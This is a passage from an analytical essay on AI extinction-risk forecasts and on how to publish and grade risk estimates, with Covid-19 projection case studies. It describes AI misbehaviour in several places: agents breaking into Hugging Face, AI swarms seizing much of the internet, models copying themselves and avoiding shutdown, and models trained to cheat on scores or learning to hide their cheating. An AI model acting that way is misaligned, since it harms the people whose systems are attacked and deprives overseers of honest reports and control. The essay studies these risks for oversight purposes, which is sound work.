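|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.1% | 0.38% |
| AI experts | 12% | 3% |

The Irish Times attributes the superforecasters' figures to the superforecasters and the experts together, which hides most of the disagreement between the two groups. Hubinger's lower bound is more than three times the experts' median for extinction and 26 times the superforecasters', even though it covers a period about an eighth as long. The superforecasters and experts made their forecasts before ChatGPT's release, so some may have changed their minds.

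The organisers couldn't wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, so they gave prizes for predicting what other participants would say. This gives people a reason to understand opposing views, but it measures agreement rather than truth, and a group that shares a mistake can score very well.

### Why survival is weak evidence

Surviving a decade is only weak evidence that the risk of extinction was low. If two estimates of the risk for that decade, 10% and 0.1%, seem equally likely to be right at the start, survival lowers the probability that the 10% estimate was right from 50% to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.999) = 47%. Years without an epidemic are also weak evidence about the risk of epidemics, but people who survived an epidemic could learn from it.

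Scoring also gives forecasters a reason to understate the risk of extinction. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, understating a risk normally leads to a worse score if the harm happens, but nobody would be alive to score forecasts after an extinction. A forecaster who publishes a probability p of extinction will therefore score p² in every future where forecasts are scored, and does best by publishing zero, whatever they believe. This is the opposite of the incentive to exaggerate a risk that is sure to be mitigated.

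A long history without extinction doesn't solve the problem, because survivors will never find their own species' extinction in their past, however dangerous that past was. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) called this bias the *anthropic shadow*.

People could survive many ways of losing control of AI, including the botnet Amodei described, so reviewers can grade his claim if they agree on what it means.

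### Events that would test the estimates sooner

A forecaster who expects extinction within a decade usually expects other things to happen first. Amodei wrote in January 2026, in a passage Lockwood quotes, that AI "may be only 1–2 years away" from autonomously building its successor, which means between January 2027 and January 2028. Suppose a forecaster multiplies a 40% chance that this happens by January 2028 by a 30% chance that extinction follows, and gets a 12% risk. If it happens by then, the estimate rises to 30%. If it doesn't, the forecaster has to lower the 12% or explain why a later date would be just as dangerous. Either result changes the estimate much more than a decade without extinction would, but neither tests the 30%.

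The tournament also included short-range questions. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced gold-medal results in July 2025, so both groups had underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. This is only a modest reason to trust the superforecasters' 0.38% estimate less, because the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 review of the short-range questions found no clear link between participants' accuracy and how much long-term risk they saw.

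In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues looked for questions that would settle more of the dispute. In spring 2023, they brought together 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, for eight weeks. The sceptics typically spent 80 hours on the project and the concerned group 31. Each group learned to summarise the other's arguments well, but their median estimates of the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 hardly converged. The concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

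Participants then looked for *cruxes*, questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. A "yes" would worry the sceptics, who wanted demonstrations rather than theory, and a "no" would reassure the concerned group. But on average, the answer should narrow the 22.7-point gap between the groups by only about 1.2 points. Neither group expected questions about AI's near-term economic effects to change their minds much, so they would learn little about extinction from the job figures in the previous section.

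Much of the disagreement was about timing. The concerned group gave a 40% chance of severe harm from AI, including extinction, within the next thousand years, and the sceptics gave 30%. The typical concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the typical sceptic by 2450. Events before 2030 will do little to show which date is more accurate.

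The Hugging Face break-in was the kind of real-world evidence the sceptics had asked for. Christiano thinks it followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would, although the agents didn't treat people as obstacles or try to take over completely. Asking the same 22 people again would show whether the break-in changed their estimates. That would test the cruxes better than their predictions of how they would react.

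### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is a month-by-month story with many claims tied to specific dates. In the story, AI systems speed up AI research, and by September 2027 the leading company has a misaligned model called Agent-4. In one of the two endings, the company keeps racing and AI later kills nearly everyone. In the other, people slow down and keep control.

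The group wants its predictions about AI's abilities to be accurate but hopes that people will avoid the deadly ending. It can check the predictions about abilities as their dates pass. In February 2026, it judged that measurable progress in 2025 had been about 65% as fast as in the story, while most of its qualitative predictions were on schedule. At that pace, Agent-4 would arrive about 45 months after publication, in early 2029, instead of 29 months after.

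Those grades support the story's general direction, but not its claim that a model like Agent-4 would turn against people. They will also become harder to interpret if companies agree to slow down, because progress will then fall behind the story's schedule. The grade for 2025 doesn't have this problem, because the calls for a slowdown that governments and companies took seriously came later.

### Prophecies and hidden judgements

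In the Los Angeles Times article *No, AI bots won’t extinguish humanity on their own* (2026), Michael Vermeer says such estimates look like forecasts but are "better understood as prophecies", because each depends on untestable assumptions about how events would lead to extinction. Vermeer, who studies the security risks of new technology at the research organisation RAND, had examined nuclear weapons, pathogens and deliberate changes to the climate with his colleagues as possible routes to extinction. They couldn't rule it out, but concluded that anyone trying to cause it would have to overcome major constraints.

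Vermeer is right about the last step, because laboratory tests and dated claims can support the view that AI will become very capable but can't show how likely a very capable AI would be to kill everyone. The same objection applies to low estimates such as the superforecasters' 0.38%, which also depend on assumptions about that step.

Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, told The Irish Times that predictions are guesses, and that people's desires influence what they expect. In her book *Prophecy*, she compares the tournament's low figures with the 30.5% chance that a group of nine forecasters gave of AI killing most of humanity by 2200. She takes the spread as a sign that "we are clueless" and that we can learn little about the world from the numbers. But she writes that the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth, which is itself a judgement about the probability.

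The usual reply to people who reject numerical estimates is that a government has to decide whether to slow AI down even without one, and its decision implies an estimate. Suppose slowing down would cost $1 trillion and halve the risk of extinction. If we value 8 billion lives at $10 million each, extinction would be a loss of $80,000 trillion, and slowing down is worthwhile if the risk is above 1 / (0.5 × 80,000) = 0.0025%. A government that refuses because the risk is unknown is acting as though the risk were below 0.0025%, or as though slowing down wouldn't work.

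The calculation doesn't estimate the risk itself, and Véliz could fairly object to putting any price on extinction. But it suggests that the dispute between 0.38% and 10% matters less to this decision than it seems, because both are far above the threshold. The assumption that slowing down would halve the risk matters more, because the risk could rise if a careful company slowed down and a careless one took the lead.

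Amodei's refusal to give a number also leaves unstated whether he thinks careful work can make the risk acceptable. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei must believe it can, because otherwise Anthropic's strategy of building advanced AI would make no sense.

### Warnings that might raise the danger

Most of the warnings in earlier sections could only reduce the harm or have no effect on it, but a warning about powerful AI may also attract people who want the power. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Marcus argues that people who said artificial general intelligence was imminent wanted to slow AI down but sped it up. He says they gave AI companies free publicity and convinced the White House that the technology was vital to the nation. He partly blames this for the US defence secretary's aggressive response when Amodei resisted some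 military uses of Anthropic's models.

Suppose the risk would be 10% if nobody published anything. If a warning leads to safety work that lowers the risk by 3 percentage points and new investment that raises it by 5, the warning increases the risk to 12%. Marcus gives no evidence about the size of either effect. Investors and officials could also see the companies' sales and advertising, so some of the race would have happened without any warnings.

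The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported Amodei's September essay, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. But President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", and Chinese state media called the proposal an attempt to hold China back. Amodei had given Chinese state media some reason to say so by saying that democracies should keep their lead over autocracies "as large as possible", as quoted in TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*. None of this shows that the essay made anybody race faster, since both governments already wanted to win.

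Fear can also do harm without a race. Véliz thinks it may paralyse people or make them hand power to anyone who promises safety. *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) calls the belief that doom is inevitable "false and self-fulfilling", presumably because people who think nothing can help won't try. This is another reason to publish the estimated risk with precautions alongside the higher risk without them.

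AI models might also learn to misbehave from predictions that they will, since the huge amounts of text that companies train them on include these warnings. AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* discusses a 2025 Anthropic experiment that tested this idea. The researchers trained one version of Claude on invented documents saying that Claude often cheated to get high scores, and another on documents saying that it never did. The first version cheated more, but the difference mostly disappeared after further training in good behaviour.

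The AI Futures Project concludes that this later training matters much more than stories on the internet, and that one more scenario is "a drop in the ocean" anyway. If the danger proved real, companies could leave such texts out of the training data or add many stories about AI behaving well. The argument is convincing about any single text, but less so about all of them together. Christiano says that when developers penalise cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly, so visible cheating may fall more than actual cheating does. Researchers can test directly whether the warnings make models behave worse by training otherwise identical models with and without them.

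### Checking the internet claim by September 2027

Amodei's 12 months end on 12 September 2027. He said that a swarm "could be capable" of taking over the internet, so the absence of an attack by then won't refute him, and evaluators have to test whether a swarm has that ability. The test should meet his own standard for evidence of danger, quoted in Lawfare, that an honest search "could also turn up evidence of a lack of danger".

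Reviewers would first have to decide how much of the internet counts. In 2024, US prosecutors said that a botnet called 911 S5 had infected computers at 19 million internet addresses. If each address stands for one device, that is about 0.1% of the world's roughly 20 billion connected devices. A botnet ten times as large would be unprecedented but still reach only about 1%. Reviewers would also have to define "persistent", for example as still present 30 days after defenders start removal.

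Evaluators could then release a swarm of the most capable agents into a sealed copy of many networks, with ordinary security and active defenders, and measure how much of it the swarm captured and how long the swarm held it. The sealing would have to be better than OpenAI's. A separate test should measure how often agents given a harmless task attack other machines, because Amodei assumed that misalignment would stay about the same as capability grew. The evaluators Anthropic has let in could test its unreleased models.

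| Result by 12 September 2027 | Grade for the claim |
|---|---|
| Agents build a persistent botnet of the agreed size | Correct about ability, and the harm has begun |
| A swarm does it only in the sealed test | Supported, even if no attack occurs |
| Swarms fall far short, and development didn't slow | Wrong about the timing |
| Swarms fall far short, and development slowed | Unresolved for the faster path |

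Success in the sealed test would be support rather than proof, because no copy can reproduce the whole internet. To tell the last two rows apart, somebody has to start recording now how much the companies slow down. If the companies delayed releases but kept training models, evaluators could still test the unreleased models, and Amodei couldn't blame the delay for a poor result.

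## How governments and AI developers should publish such estimates

Whether anyone can grade Amodei's claim about the internet depends largely on what he and the evaluators write down before September 2027. In 2020, the British government caused problems by presenting a projection before publishing the details behind it.

### The chart of 4,000 deaths a day

On 31 October 2020, Boris Johnson announced a second lockdown for England at a televised press conference. Before he spoke, Patrick Vallance, the chief scientific adviser, and Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer, showed a chart of possible Covid-19 deaths that winter. The highest line passed 4,000 deaths a day. The Independent wrote that this could happen "unless action was taken".

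The BBC reported in *Covid* that the line came from a model by Public Health England and Cambridge University. The projection was weeks old, and an updated version of the model had already given a lower figure. Howdon and Heneghan (2020), in *SAGE models overestimation of deaths*, compared the chart's four models with actual deaths. They had to read most values off the chart with software because they didn't have the data.

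| Model | Deaths projected for 1 November |
|---|---|
| Public Health England and Cambridge | 1,000 |
| Imperial College | 486 |
| London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine | 266 |
| Warwick | 234 |
| Actual daily average | just over 200 |

Nobody can check the projected peak of 4,000 deaths a day, because the lockdown began on 5 November. (British deaths peaked at roughly 1,300 a day in January 2021, after more restrictions and the arrival of a more contagious variant.) But the projections also covered the weeks before the lockdown, and the one that produced the 4,000 figure was already almost five times too high. That was a good reason to show the newer version, though it doesn't prove that the winter peak was wrong by the same factor.

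Critics had also attacked Vallance's September warning that there could be 200 deaths a day by mid-November. Simon Clarke, a microbiologist quoted by the Science Media Centre, pointed out that England had almost reached that number in the last week of October. This was two weeks early and despite new restrictions, so the warning was hardly an exaggeration.

The Office for Statistics Regulation, which oversees official statistics in the UK, objected on 5 November that the public couldn't check what officials had shown. The government had published the sources for the slides three days late, and it hadn't openly shared the data and assumptions behind the "reasonable worst case" that Johnson mentioned. The regulator didn't judge the model. Its head, Humpherson (2023), later explained to the UK's Covid-19 inquiry that auditing models isn't its job. In *Why trust and transparency are vital in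 a pandemic*, the regulator asked governments to publish a model's results, methods and key assumptions together. Vallance (2020), in *Transparency of data and information related to COVID-19*, agreed that timing mattered, but said his office didn't own the data and sometimes had to wait for approval.

The missing assumptions left people unsure which estimate was the reasonable worst case. The Independent treated the 4,000 as the reasonable worst case, while Clarke said that the lockdown came because England had already exceeded the reasonable worst case. They can't both have been right, because 200 deaths a day doesn't exceed a projection of 1,000. Days later, the government corrected a different chart from the same briefing, cutting the top of its range for early December from about 1,500 deaths a day to 1,010, according to City AM's *Government backtracks on Covid death charts used to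 justify lockdown*. That correction fixed a plotting error in the ranges and was unrelated to the 4,000 estimate.

### Worst cases that readers take for predictions

The British government writes a reasonable worst case for every danger in its National Risk Register. This lets officials assess and compare risks consistently, according to guidance released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024).

In the UK's 2026 National Risk Register, the worst case for a pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen is that up to half the population falls ill. The government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) puts the chance of this at 5–25% over five years. The Cabinet Office says such scenarios are "not a prediction of what is most likely to happen".

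People probably still misread these scenarios, because each scenario is vivid and its probability is only a number in a table. The word "reasonable" can add to the confusion, since in everyday English a reasonable expectation is something you think will happen. The register also gives only one main scenario for each risk, so a journalist who wants a figure can't quote one from a milder scenario.

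Governments can also choose the wrong worst case. The Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan 2026 Implementation Report* (2026) acknowledges that the UK had based its pandemic scenario on influenza before Covid-19 arrived. It also lists the past year's heatwaves, storms, attacks and outbreaks, but doesn't compare them with the probabilities in earlier registers. Such a comparison would need care because, according to the government, some ratings changed as a result of its own efforts to prevent threats.

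AI has no rating of its own on the register's main scale. When an MP asked whether the next edition would include loss of control over AI, the minister replied that the government treats AI as a *chronic risk*, a long-term problem that it assesses separately (Jarvis, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*).

### Experiments on wording and trust

Officials often worry that admitting uncertainty will reduce public trust in them. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested this in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, which reports five experiments with 5,780 people, including one experiment on the BBC News website. Participants read a figure, such as a change in unemployment, either alone, with a numerical range, or with a sentence warning that it could be higher or lower. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the figure and its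 source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words. These figures described the present or recent past, so the result may not hold for estimates of AI risk, where experts' estimates can differ by a factor of 200.

Readers also often misinterpret phrases such as "very likely". Budescu and colleagues (2014) showed sentences from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) to more than 10,000 people in 24 countries. Readers typically took the phrases to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, and did better when the numerical range stood next to the phrase. In a similar experiment, Wintle and colleagues (2019) tested 924 people on the phrases that American intelligence analysts use. Readers' interpretations matched the official meaning 32% of the time without any guide, and 66% of the time with the range in brackets. Offering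 a table of the official meanings through a link or a pop-up didn't help much, so the NCSC's yardstick, which readers have to look up separately, probably doesn't help much either.

The evidence on false alarms is mixed. Simmons and Sutter (2009) studied American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and compared areas with different shares of false warnings. Where that share was one standard deviation higher, a tornado killed 12–29% more people, other things being equal. But Lim and colleagues (2019) surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States and found that the actual share of false alarms in their county didn't predict whether they took shelter. Residents also thought warnings were more accurate than they were.

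Deaths are a more objective measure than people's accounts of what they did, but areas with many false alarms may also differ in ways that Simmons and Sutter couldn't account for. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) avoided both problems by using a game. Players decided each night whether to salt a town's roads, using advice that was sometimes a false alarm. Slightly reducing false alarms didn't significantly change whether players followed the advice. Adding the probability of frost made them follow it more often and make better decisions. But this was only a game, and salting a road costs much less than a lockdown.

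A tornado warning doesn't stop the tornado, so residents can see which alarms were false. When a response to an AI warning prevents the harm, the public may count a true alarm as a false one. Even a small loss of trust after each apparent false alarm could then do harm, because the most effective warnings would damage trust most.

### What existing rules ask for

Several sets of rules already cover part of what a reviewer needs. The table compares three of them with two guides for scientists and one international scientific report.

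| Text | Probabilities | Assumptions about mitigation | Later review |
|---|---|---|---|
| US intelligence directive ICD 203 | Yes, in phrases with fixed ranges | Authors must state key assumptions of any kind | Of the quality of the analysis |
| IPCC guidance on uncertainty | Yes, if the evidence is good enough | Stated through scenarios | None required |
| Runge and colleagues' guidance on epidemics | Yes, within each scenario | Yes | Encouraged |
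| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Yes, but words or scores are enough | Yes, about the company's own safeguards | Of the company's safety framework, yearly |
| California's SB 53 | No | The company describes its safeguards | Of the company's safety framework, yearly |
| International AI Safety Report 2026 | Seldom gives them | Describes safeguards and their limits | New editions, but no grading of old ones |

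ICD 203 comes closest to requiring early signs. Under the directive, analysts should explain what follows if an assumption proves wrong and, where appropriate, name indicators that would change their judgement. However, its terms for probability differ from those used elsewhere. An event with a 40% chance is "unlikely" to an American analyst, a "realistic possibility" to a British one and "about as likely as not" to the IPCC.

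The IPCC asks authors to consider rating the certainty of causes and effects separately, since an effect can be nearly certain if its cause occurs, even when the cause is unlikely. But climate scientists usually give no probability for the emissions scenarios themselves. Runge, Shea and colleagues (2024), in *Scenario design for infectious disease projections*, describe the same practice in epidemiology and explain how to turn a set of scenarios into a forecast by giving each one a probability.

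Under the EU code, companies have to estimate the probability and severity of harm. They also have to estimate when they will have a model in a higher risk category, and justify the date. They send their full assessments to the EU's AI Office but publish summaries only as far as necessary to assess or reduce the risks, so the public may never see a number.

SB 53, a 2025 law for developers of the most advanced models, has the clearest definition of harm. It defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. Developers must publish summaries of their assessments of this risk, but they don't have to give a probability. The law also forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It protects reasonable statements made in good faith,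 but a company's lawyers might still prefer "cannot rule out" to an estimate such as "2%".

None of these texts requires authors to give the risk with and without a response, say how likely each response is, and publish a grade afterwards.

### A standard for estimates meant to prevent harm

Anyone who publishes such an estimate should:

- name the harm and say how to measure it
- give the estimate for the mitigation they expect, for no new mitigation, and for stronger mitigation
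- give the chance that each of these conditions holds
- set a date
- name earlier signs that would change the estimate
- declare their interests
- lodge the estimate with an outsider before the response begins
- publish a review after the date

If authors don't choose a measure in advance, they can pick a flattering one later. In April 2020, the British government claimed to have met its target of 100,000 coronavirus tests a day, but its figure included tests that it had only put in the post. Humpherson recalls that the UK Statistics Authority had to ask whether the target meant testing capacity, tests carried out, results received or people tested.

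A government can see from the three estimates what it would gain by acting, as long as their conditions are defined exactly. "No new mitigation" should still include the precautions people take on their own. This scenario may be worth estimating even if nobody expects it to happen. Runge and colleagues note that the Covid-19 Scenario Modeling Hub projected a winter without vaccines after regulators had already approved one, because the comparison showed what vaccination would achieve.

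A summary can easily misstate the conditions behind an estimate, as the UK's Covid-19 inquiry showed. The inquiry's summary said modelling had "established" that a mandatory lockdown a week earlier would have cut deaths in England's first wave by 48%, or about 23,000. The Office for Statistics Regulation objected to the certainty of this claim in *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*. The regulator had also learned from Neil Ferguson, who gave the evidence, that the model moved the voluntary measures of 16 March a week earlier too, so the summary had wrongly credited the whole effect to the lockdown. In *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, the inquiry's secretary, Connah, accepted that "established" was too definite, but replied that the academic paper hadn't made clear that the voluntary measures were also moved.

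Stating how likely each of an estimate's conditions is stops authors from frightening people with a condition that will almost certainly never hold. This can be politically awkward, since no minister wants to announce a 30% chance that the government will break its promises. An outside panel of forecasters could supply that probability instead.

An estimate that gives a probability also needs to state the period it covers. The National Risk Register rates malicious risks over two years and other risks over five, but plots both on the same scale. A risk in the 1–5% band therefore has an annual chance of about 0.5–2.5% if it is a cyber attack and 0.2–1% if it is a flood. A reader who compares their positions on the chart will underestimate how likely the cyber attack is relative to the flood.

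Reviewers can check an estimate against early signs before its date arrives, but only if those signs can be measured. Runge and colleagues suggest choosing scenario assumptions partly by whether they can be measured, because some values, such as the effect of a particular restriction, may never be known.

A declaration of interests isn't enough to correct for bias. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) had advisers help other people estimate the value of coins in a jar, and paid some advisers more if the estimates were high. Advisers who had to disclose this incentive exaggerated more, and the people they advised didn't discount the advice enough to make up for it. An AI developer that declares its interest should therefore also publish an estimate by someone who doesn't share it.

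Filing the estimate early prevents authors from improving it once they know what happened, and keeps a record of what they meant. When Runge and colleagues looked back at two years of the Hub's work, they had trouble working out the purpose of each round, even though they had kept notes. Authors who revise an estimate should file the new version too, so that nobody presents the old one as current.

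A good review separates errors in the conditions an estimate assumed from errors in its reasoning. Hausfather and colleagues (2020) did this for 17 projections of global temperature published between 1970 and 2007. Ten matched what happened, and 14 did after the researchers corrected for differences between assumed and actual emissions and other influences on the climate. Without this correction, four climate models would have been blamed for errors in those assumptions.

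### One sentence rewritten

In 2025, the NCSC said there was a "realistic possibility" that critical systems would become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027 if defences lagged or didn't change. Here is an example of how it might have written this under the standard. All the numbers, dates and arrangements in the example are invented.

> In May 2025, licensed testers using the best available AI broke into 30 of 100 randomly chosen systems that run British power stations, water supplies and hospitals. They will repeat the test on a new sample in November 2027. The chance that they break into 40 or more is 80% if operators keep their current defences, 45% if operators carry out their existing plans, which we expect to lag behind attackers, and 15% if operators also replace all outdated technology. We put the chances of these three conditions at 10%, 70% and 20%, which makes our overall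 forecast 43%. If an AI model completes a simulated attack against active defenders before the end of 2026, we will raise the 45% to 60%. We advise these operators, and our funding depends partly on how serious ministers think the threat is. We lodged this estimate with the National Audit Office before publishing it, and will publish a review of it by February 2028.

The forecast is 0.1 × 80% + 0.7 × 45% + 0.2 × 15% = 42.5%. The estimate for defences that lag is still the NCSC's "realistic possibility" (45%), but a minister can now see that replacing outdated technology would lower the risk by 30 percentage points.

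The example uses test results because the number of real attacks also depends on how hard attackers try. Such tests are feasible, since testers already imitate real attackers against banks' live systems under a Bank of England scheme called CBEST. Each test needs a new sample of systems, because operators will repair whatever the testers find. The sample should also be larger than 100. With 100 systems, the chance of 40 or more break-ins by luck would be about 1 in 14 even if nothing had changed. With 400, the chance of a rise from 30% to 40% by luck would be about 1 in 1,000.

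The testers could also keep sealed copies of some systems with the defences they had in May 2025, and attack the copies with the AI available in November 2027. This would partly test the 80% estimate even if operators improve the defences of the real systems. The copies would have no staff to notice an intruder, so the result would probably overstate the danger.

### Precision, alarm and secrecy

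Some people object that precise figures mislead because readers take a figure such as 43% for a measurement. There is some evidence for this concern. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) found that the weaker forecasters among national security officials became more overconfident when they had to put numbers on their own judgements. But officials who read numerical estimates were more cautious about risky actions and more willing to gather information first.

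Vague estimates also have drawbacks. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) found that rounding nearly 900,000 geopolitical forecasts to a few broad categories, as words like "likely" do, made them less accurate. Jenkins, Harris and Lark (2019) found that experts who had called an event unlikely lost less credibility when it happened if they had given a number. Authors with little evidence can publish a range, such as 20–60%, and say where it came from. They should tell readers even if they can't narrow the range further than 1–90%.

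A second worry is that the standard will weaken warnings. An author who publishes an estimate of 15% next to one of 80% gives people a reason to relax. One who exaggerates may get more action and, as the scoring examples showed, may never be penalized for it. Results from the road-salt game suggest that stating a probability needn't make people ignore a warning, but the game didn't include probabilities as low as 0.3%, which many readers may treat as zero. It would help to state the size of the harm in the same sentence as the probability and to compare the risk with a familiar one over the same period. The author can still put the most alarming figure first. Some readers will still be less frightened than they would have been by "4,000 deaths a day", and in an emergency that could lead to more deaths. But a government that needs people to accept restrictions for months also needs them to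 believe its later estimates.

The objection that publishing helps attackers is strongest for the early signs and test results. A list of the hospitals that failed would show attackers which ones to target, and an AI developer's explanation of how its model might help make a virus would give them instructions. Authors can leave out methods and names and still publish the national total, the probabilities and the date. The National Risk Register, the public version of a classified assessment, works this way. SB 53 lets developers remove passages for security, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full text for five years.

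The full version should go to a reviewer with the necessary clearance, who can grade it and publish the grade. The public then has to trust the reviewer instead of the author. Publishing a hash of the secret text, as Anthropic did for its bug reports, would at least let the reviewer confirm that nobody had changed it. For some dangers, an attacker could learn where to look just from knowing that an estimate exists. In those cases, the author should file the estimate in secret and publish it once defenders have dealt with the weakness.
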